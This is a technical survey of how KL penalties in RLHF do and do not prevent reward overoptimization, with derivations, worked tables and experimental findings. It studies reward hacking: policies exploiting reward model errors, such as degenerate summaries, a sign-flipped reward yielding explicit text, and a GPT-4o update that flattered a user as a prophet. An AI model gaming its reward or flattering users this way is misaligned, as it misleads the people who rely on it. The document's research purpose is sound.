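# When KL regularization fails to prevent reward overoptimization

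## Reward models, overoptimization and the KL penalty

KL regularization keeps a machine-learning model close to its starting point during training. Developers of language models use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers people prefer. RLHF relies on an automatic score that only imperfectly reflects people's judgment. If training pushes the score high enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising, a problem researchers call reward overoptimization. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the score and grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

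### From human comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI used the standard procedure to train InstructGPT, an assistant based on the language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process. GPT-3 had already learned to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training started from this fine-tuned model.

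A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. This probability distribution is called a policy. From here on, "the policy" means the model being trained, and "the reference policy" means a frozen copy of the starting model.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reason for using rankings is practical. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to give texts an absolute score in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the scores were too inconsistent for fine distinctions, and simple comparisons were almost as useful.

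The next step is to fit a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Fitting adjusts it until the difference between two answers' scores matches the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance, that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

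In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads the answers at this stage. Ziegler's team trained the reward model on at most 60,000 human labels, but trained the policy on two million scored answers.

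RLHF works well. Ouyang's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it after supervised fine-tuning and before a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

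### Proxy reward and true utility

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, U. The designers want answers with high true utility, V. The reward error, X, is the difference between the two, so U = V + X. When X is large and positive, the reward model scores an answer much higher than its true utility.

On ordinary answers, a reward model predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. Ouyang's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 70 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. But these figures come from answers much like the ones in the training data, so they are weak evidence of how well the models judge unusual answers.

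A reward model's errors can be systematic even on ordinary answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 83 percent of the time, nearly matching a separate group of human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the humans. So the reward model overrated length, and the policies trained with it wrote longer summaries. A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post, but after the team controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about five percentage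 points.

X also includes errors in the labels. Ziegler's summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The researchers had not wanted this, and they suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, even a reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would have rewarded copying.

Errors of this kind matter more once training starts to select for them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean that further optimization against a learned model eventually hurts the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the stricter condition that true reward must fall as proxy reward rises, so overoptimization begins at the point in training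 where this starts to happen. A reward model that only overrates the policy does not meet this definition. If proxy reward U rises by 3 while true utility V rises by 1, the score is misleading, but training is still improving the policy.

Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy has been trained toward the wrong objective but, as Lambert points out, it has become better at earning the proxy reward and will keep earning it on new prompts.

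Severe overoptimization is easy to see in a policy's output. Stiennon's team deliberately overoptimized one policy against an early reward model. The policy's summary of a post about a landlord who would not fix a fridge included the words "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The other published summaries from this policy follow nearly the same template, whatever the post is about. Milder cases are harder to spot. Lambert lists wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model endorsed a user's belief that they were a god and a prophet.

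### Measuring the distance and charging for it

The KL penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, supplies one. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, then average these logarithms over the answers the policy gives:

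KL = Σ policy(y) · ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

where y runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives the short one 90 percent of the time. If training moves the policy to an even split, the KL divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. If the policy always gives the long answer, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If it always gives the short answer, the divergence is only 0.11 nats. Moving probability onto a rare answer therefore increases the divergence much more than dropping that answer does. KL divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the even-split case changes it from 0.51 to 0.37 nats, so it is not strictly a distance, although researchers often call it one.

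Training with the penalty then maximizes

E[U] − β · KL

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers and β, the KL coefficient, is the price in reward of each nat of divergence. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

For example, suppose the short answer has a true utility of 1 and no reward error, while the long answer has a true utility of 0.5 and a reward error of 1.5. The proxy reward is then 1 for the short answer and 2 for the long answer.

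| Share of long answers | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | KL (nats) | Penalized score, β = 1 | Penalized score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

Without a penalty, training would take the policy to the bottom row, where the proxy reward is highest and the true utility lowest. With β at 0.1, it would still end up very close to that row. With β at 1, the reference scores higher than both alternatives in the table, but the best mix, given by a simple formula, has about 23 percent long answers. Even this heavy penalty therefore lets through some of the proxy's error. The last two columns don't depend on true utility, so the penalty would have held the policy back just as much if the long answer had deserved its score of 2.

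Real answers run to hundreds of words, so there are too many possible answers to sum over. Instead, the program samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under both models and takes the difference, which on average equals the KL divergence. Because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, this difference is a sum over tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is usually applied at each token and the reward model's score is added at the end.

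Ziegler's team set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in other experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target of 6 or 10 nats. A policy that always gave one answer would have a divergence of 10 nats if the reference gave that answer about once in 22,000 tries. The policy that wrote about the stubborn landlord had a divergence of 250 nats.

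### Where the penalty came from and what it was for

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that studies agents that maximize a reward while staying near some prior behavior. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to models that generate sequences. It took a network that had learned to write melodies from data and trained it to follow rules of music theory as well. The rules did not fully describe good music, so a network that optimized them alone could lose what it had learned from real tunes. The penalty kept it near the original network. The paper also used this method to generate drug-like molecules.

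Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The rewards included signs of a happy user, such as laughter and positive sentiment, and points for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, with lines like "where did you say to me?" With it, the replies stayed plausible and became more cheerful and polite, and people rated these chatbots higher than the ones trained without it. But according to a footnote, even with the penalty, the trained chatbots got no better ratings for quality than the original model had before any reinforcement learning, although they drew more of the rewarded reactions from users.

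Ziegler's team then extended the penalty to large pretrained language models, using a reward model learned from human comparisons, and Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams kept it. The penalty serves several purposes in these papers.

One job of the KL penalty is to keep the text fluent and varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which only maximizes reward ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. When Ziegler's team trained a model to write positive text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which received an automatic sentiment score of 99.97 percent positive. With a bonus for variety, the model produced different gibberish with the same score. In the team's experiments on style, the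 penalty was part of the task because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a text was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The penalty can also stabilize training. The chatbot had to learn from a fixed set of recorded conversations, and its estimates of future reward were noisy. An algorithm that always picks the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates. Staying near the original model kept the chatbot to replies for which it had some data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, still discusses the penalty under the heading of training stability.

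The KL penalty's most important role in limiting overoptimization is to keep the policy's answers where the reward model is accurate. Stiennon's team wanted to keep the policy's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on, and Ouyang's team added the penalty specifically to mitigate overoptimization. This is sensible because the reward model was trained largely on answers from the reference policy or similar models, so a policy that stays close to the reference should mostly give answers that the reward model can score accurately.

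The KL penalty can succeed at one of these jobs without succeeding at another. A bug in Ziegler's code once reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text coherent but could not correct the reversed reward.

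A KL penalty toward a reference policy remains the most popular regularizer in this kind of training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use one as of 2026, though some recipes leave it out. Reading a few samples is enough to check whether the penalty has kept the text fluent, but it is much harder to tell whether it has kept the reward error small, because the designers cannot measure that error. When does limiting the KL divergence also limit the damage that reward error can do?

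## How the penalty reweights a model's answers

For any proxy reward U and KL coefficient β, a short formula gives the optimal policy, the one with the highest penalized score. The formula uses only U, β and the reference policy, so anyone can work out how a given error in U would change the optimal policy without training a model.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt. The task is to find probabilities for all the possible answers that add up to 1 and make E[U] − β · KL as large as possible. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the usual derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ, a constant that enforces the sum of 1, then differentiate with respect to the probability of one answer y and set the result to zero:

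U(y) − β · ( ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Every answer has its own equation, but β and λ are the same in all of them. Solving for the probability gives

policy(y) = reference(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp(U(y)/β) over all answers. This operation is called exponential tilting: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(U/β), then divide by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

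In the earlier example, the reference gave a short answer 90 percent of the time and a long one 10 percent of the time, with proxy rewards of 1 for the short answer and 2 for the long one. With β at 1, the weights are 0.9 · e = 2.45 and 0.1 · e² = 0.74, so the long answer's share is 0.74/3.19, or 23 percent. With β at 0.1, the extra point of reward multiplies the long answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its share rises to 99.96 percent.

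Adding a constant to every score leaves the answers' probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each answer's weight and Z by the same factor. A reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore has no effect. An answer that the reference never gives stays at zero probability, however high its score. Any other answer becomes more likely only if its proxy reward is above β · ln Z, which is 1.16 in the example with β at 1.

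The same quantity, β · ln Z, is the highest penalized score that any policy can reach. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy's penalized score falls short of β · ln Z by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. In the example, the reference scores 1.10 and the tilted policy scores 1.16. The difference of 0.06 equals the reference's KL divergence from the tilted policy, in nats.

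All of this requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many answers, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes for texts of limited length. If scores have no upper limit and very high ones are common enough, Z is infinite and there is no optimum.

The formula also describes an ideal that real training may not reach, because the network may be unable to represent the tilted policy or training may stop too soon. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of failure: a target that does not capture what people want, and a poor approximation of the target. Reward error is a failure of the first kind. A better training algorithm can't fix this failure and may make it worse by bringing the policy closer to the wrong target.

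### A penalty and a cap

Developers can cap the KL divergence instead of fixing β, which leads to the same family of policies. Suppose the optimum at some β has a divergence of 3 nats. Any other policy within 3 nats has a penalty no larger than the optimum's, so if it had a higher proxy reward, it would also have a higher penalized score than the optimum, which is impossible. The tilted policy is therefore also the best one under a cap of 3 nats.

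Conversely, each cap on the divergence has a matching β, because the divergence of the optimum rises continuously from zero as β falls from a very large value. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the solution under a cap is unique and is a tilted policy, with the tilt just strong enough to make the divergence equal the cap. This holds until the policy gives only the top-scoring answer. In the two-answer example, that happens at 2.30 nats, and a cap looser than that has no effect.

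*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that varying β traces the highest average proxy reward achievable at each KL divergence. The curve runs from the reference model to plain reward maximization among the answers the reference can give.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, caps the average divergence over prompts. A single β then works for all of them, and the model diverges more on prompts where it gains more reward for the same divergence. Yang's team caps each prompt separately, which generally requires a different β for each one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that developers often adjust β during training to reach a set divergence, as Ziegler's team did.

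Yang and colleagues show that a cleverer algorithm can't get the same proxy reward within the same cap while avoiding the answers that the reward model overrates. If a policy respects the cap and its average proxy reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β nats. Two methods that both come close to the best possible proxy reward under the same cap therefore give almost the same answers, including the overrated ones. To avoid the overrated answers, a method has to give up some proxy reward, use a different reward or measure distance in another way.

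### The tilted policy as a Bayesian update

Korbak et al. interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over possibilities, multiplies each possibility's probability by how well it fits the evidence, and renormalizes to get a posterior distribution. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(U/β) is how well an answer fits the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior.

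The team treats the score as evidence about an imagined yes-or-no label on each answer, where yes means "optimal". With β at 1, the probability of a yes is exp(U), where U is the answer's score. This requires scores of zero or below, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant from all of them. The tilted policy is then the distribution of reference answers that received a yes. For instance, if the score is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted policy is the reference distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

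Rejection sampling can draw from the tilted policy without any training. In the two-answer example with β at 1, we first subtract 2 from both scores, so that the long answer has 0 and the short one −1. We then draw 1,000 answers from the reference, keep all of the roughly 100 long ones, and keep each short one with probability exp(−1), or 37 percent. About 331 of the 900 short answers remain, so long answers make up 100 of the 431 kept, which is again 23 percent. This method is usually unworkable for real language models because it would reject nearly every answer, but it shows how the penalty reweights the reference's answers.

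In the Bayesian reading, the penalty keeps text fluent because the prior is the reference model, which favors fluent text. The posterior favors it too, unless the reward scores favor less fluent text.

In the Bayesian reading, β sets how strongly the reward model's score counts as evidence. Halving β squares every factor exp(U/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice, so a small β treats the reward model as very reliable. A reward model may be reliable on ordinary answers and badly wrong on strange ones, but the same β applies to all of them. The update therefore doesn't discount the score where it is least reliable, and wrong scores lead to a wrong posterior even if the update is computed correctly.

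Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward during RLHF rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak's team lists this as a fact that its account doesn't explain. The distribution of scores may explain it.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose that among answers drawn from the reference policy, true utility V and reward error X are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Independence means that good answers are as likely to be overrated as bad ones.

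Since U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Tilting therefore acts on V and X separately, and they stay independent. The density of V is proportional to exp(−v²/2). Multiplying it by exp(v/β) and completing the square gives a density proportional to exp(−(v − 1/β)²/2), which is the same bell curve with its mean raised by 1/β. The mean of X also rises by 1/β, so the average proxy reward rises by 2/β. Shifting a normal distribution of variance 1 by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats from the original, so the two shifts together give 1/β² nats.

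| β | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The gain in proxy reward is always 2 · √KL, which matches the linear relationship with √KL that Bai's team saw. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. The table also confirms that the policy stops where the gain in proxy reward per extra nat falls to β. At a divergence of 4 nats, proxy reward rises at a rate of 0.5 per nat, so a β of 0.5 makes the policy stop there.

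No policy can gain more reward at a given KL than this curve shows, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives a bound of σ · √(2 · KL). The proxy reward here has a variance of 2, so the bound is 2 · √KL, which the tilted policy reaches. Mroueh proves the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Faster gains are possible only when the reward has heavier tails under the reference policy.

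The ceiling depends on how the scores are distributed, not on whether they are right. If V were the same for every answer and X had a variance of 2, the proxy reward would rise along the same curve, but the answers would not improve. A smooth square-root rise in proxy reward is therefore not evidence that a model is improving.

True utility gets half of the proxy gain in the table because the two variances are equal. In general V gains Var(V)/β and X gains Var(X)/β, so the share that goes to true utility is

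Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

If the error has three times the variance of true utility, the share is a quarter. Gao and colleagues derive the same share and conclude that true reward would always rise with the proxy if independent noise of this kind were the only problem. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

In the Gaussian example, the proxy reward exaggerates the improvement, but true utility never stops rising, so overoptimization never occurs. Because β does not appear in the formula for the share, the penalty limits how much true utility and error the policy acquires without changing their proportions. A designer who cared only about true utility would set β as close to zero as possible.

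The result also holds for light-tailed distributions other than the normal, meaning those in which the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. The result does not hold when the errors are heavy-tailed.

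### Best-of-n sampling

There is a simpler way to optimize a proxy reward, and many experiments use it alongside reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no parameters, but the answers it keeps still follow a different distribution from the reference's, so best-of-n has a KL divergence too. The usual formula is

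KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The divergence grows very slowly, which is why Gao's team needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so we can replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the reference's answers, written as a number between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the ratio between its density and the reference's. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, over the winning answers. Among them, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

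The step to percentiles assumes that scores vary continuously and that no two answers share one. A language model with a finite set of possible answers never quite meets these conditions. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when they hold and otherwise gives an upper bound under weak assumptions. Many earlier papers had assumed that the formula was exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, using a model with two equally likely answers. At most, best-of-n can always give the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

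The error is small when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. For n = 60,000, that probability would have to be below about one in 100 billion to guarantee an error under 0.1 nats. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, is well below that limit, with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. So the formula works for answers of a paragraph or more but is unreliable for prompts that call for a word or a number.

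Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while exponential tilting also depends on their size, but the two give similar results. In the Gaussian example, best-of-1,000 raises proxy reward by about 4.6 and true utility by 2.3, while the tilted policy at the same 5.9 nats raises them by 4.9 and 2.4. Yang's team proved that the two methods become equivalent for long answers if the model picks each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Real models satisfy neither assumption, so the proof is a reason to expect similar behavior, not a guarantee.

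### No term for true utility

V appears nowhere in the formula for the tilted policy. For any two answers a and b,

policy(a) / policy(b) = [ reference(a) / reference(b) ] · exp( (U(a) − U(b)) / β )

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain how image generators exploit their reward. If the reference gives a and b equally often, the first factor is 1, and the answer with the higher proxy reward becomes more likely, by the same factor whether it deserves its score or the reward model has overrated it. If a and b have equal proxy rewards, their relative probability stays the same as under the reference, even if the reference favors the worse answer.

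The penalty holds back rare answers, whatever their quality, but a low β can overcome that. In an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, good answers have a true utility of 0 and bad ones −1, and an automatic judge scores the good ones correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is 1 and the reference gives a bad answer once in 1,000 tries, the judge looks accurate on the reference's own answers, with a mean squared error of 0.004. With β at 1, bad answers make up only 0.3 percent of the tilted policy's output. With β at 0.1, they make up 96 percent, at a divergence of 6.4 nats, which is between the two targets that Ziegler's team used. The errors here are bounded, so heavy tails don't cause this failure. Unlike in the Gaussian example, only the bad answers have errors, so every increase in proxy reward comes from giving more of them.

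## How true quality rises and falls as a reward model is optimized

We cannot tell from the formula for the tilted policy whether training on a real reward model will make answers worse. True utility never falls if the model's errors resemble those in the Gaussian example, but it falls from the start if they resemble the overrated bad answers. Measuring what happens is expensive because people would have to judge answers from many stages of training and for many reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large reward model.

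### A large reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang's team had trained for InstructGPT. Its score, the gold reward, represents true utility. Gao's team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The smaller models' scores were the proxy reward. The policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate InstructGPT's human-written demonstrations.

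The team then optimized each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for one set that tested its effect. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also does.

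One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward was back up to 0.55. Because the gold reward is this erratic on single prompts, the team looked for patterns in averages over many prompts.

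### The two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (A − B·ln d)

A and B replace the paper's alpha and beta here because β already stands for the KL coefficient. A sets the size of the early gain, and B sets how fast losses reduce it. Both take different values for the two methods and for each reward model. The square root is a natural choice because proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to it.

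For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its derivative, A − 2B·d, is zero. This happens at d = A/(2B), where the gold reward is A²/(4B). (A caption in the paper mislabels the distance A/(2B) as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is A − B·ln d − B, so the peak is at d = exp(A/B − 1), where the gold reward is B·d.

Here is an example with invented coefficients.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n (A = 1, B = 0.25) | Gold reward, reinforcement learning (A = 0.6, B = 0.24) |
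|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 49 | 7 | out of reach | 0.93 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.47 |

Best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. It has lost the whole gain by 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.08, and loses its gain at 148 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the gain disappears at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

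Gao's team chose the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because the team settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it predicted the result well when they then ran best-of-60,000 (10 nats). They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

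The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. The curve must be wrong near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The team also tried d · (A − B·d^γ), with γ as a third coefficient. This formula gives the best-of-n curve when γ is 1, but the best fits had a small γ, which makes it almost the same as the logarithmic formula.

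Later work found the same rise and fall with other models and methods, but did not establish which formula describes it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. As the divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries more often and then less often. The logarithmic curve and a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, both fitted these results well. *RePO* (2025) reuses the logarithmic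 curve with a different distance, the margin by which a policy favors preferred answers over rejected ones. The logarithmic curve is useful for summarizing data, but because it fits so many cases, its fit is weak evidence about what causes the fall.

### Does quality always fall?

Best-of-n is simple enough for theory to narrow down how true reward can change as n grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that it changes direction at most once, so it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more general rule based on a plot of the average true quality of the reference policy's answers at each proxy-reward rank. The best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than this plot does, so at most one change is guaranteed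 only if the plot itself has at most one. For example, if answers are good above the median, poor in the top 1 percent and good again in the top 0.01 percent, true reward under best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again.

The plot also shows why a reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide. At n = 64, about half of the winning answers come from the top 1 percent of the ranking, and mistakes confined to that 1 percent barely change the model's average accuracy over all answers.

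Gui and colleagues tested this on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, so they needed no gold model. True quality rarely fell, and only in code generation. But most of these tests used only 32 answers per prompt (a KL divergence of 2.5 nats), so a fall at larger n would not have shown up. A separate test used 256 answers per mathematics problem and found no statistically supported fall when the reward model could see the question. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256.

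A fall in true quality is common but not inevitable. Whether it happens depends on the reward model, the task, and how far the optimization goes.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models did better under both methods. For best-of-n, A and B both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of A worked for all sizes, and only B fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in B shift the peak a lot. If A stays at 0.6 while B falls from 0.24 to 0.20, the peak moves from 20 to 55 nats and its height rises from 1.08 to 1.48.

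Larger size still helps with newer kinds of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using judges that compare two stories and write out a verdict. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. A 4-billion-parameter policy generally earned better gold ratings when trained with larger judges. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the 14-billion-parameter one worked best, despite being much larger than the policy.

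More data also helped in Gao's experiments, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. Above the threshold, larger reward models improved faster, but they did not need much less data to reach it. The paper warns that some of the team's other internal results contradicted this last finding.

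Gao's team could not find a simple rule for how A and B change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one for the height of the peak, based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew very slowly, in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were indistinguishable. A curve in √M fitted much worse.

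The theory behind the rule treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers and none about any others. A policy can do no better than picking the best of those answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is about √(2·ln 2M) standard deviations above average. A KL divergence of K nats limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, as in the Gaussian example. The lower of the two limits applies, so it makes sense to let K grow with ln M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. This is only a rough guide to the budget, because a real reward model does generalize to answers it has not seen, and the experiments only reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy.

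Gao's team also suspected that two reward models with the same error on test comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of the model size and amount of data behind that error, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between accuracy and robustness. One of their judges, which reasoned in writing before each verdict, agreed with the gold judge 79.2 percent of the time partway through its training and 82.3 percent at the end, but the earlier, less accurate version produced the better policy. Judges that reasoned were also more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but policies trained with them reached lower peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so the results may have been biased toward verdict-only judges, and a small check with a different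 judge was inconclusive.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, even though a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Using the Bayesian reading of the penalty, Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better prior, with the reward model's scores counting as the same evidence for both policies.

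Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists Gao's finding beside one from Rafailov and colleagues, whose 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. The two findings are hard to compare directly because a policy trained with DPO also acts as its own reward model, so making it larger improves both.

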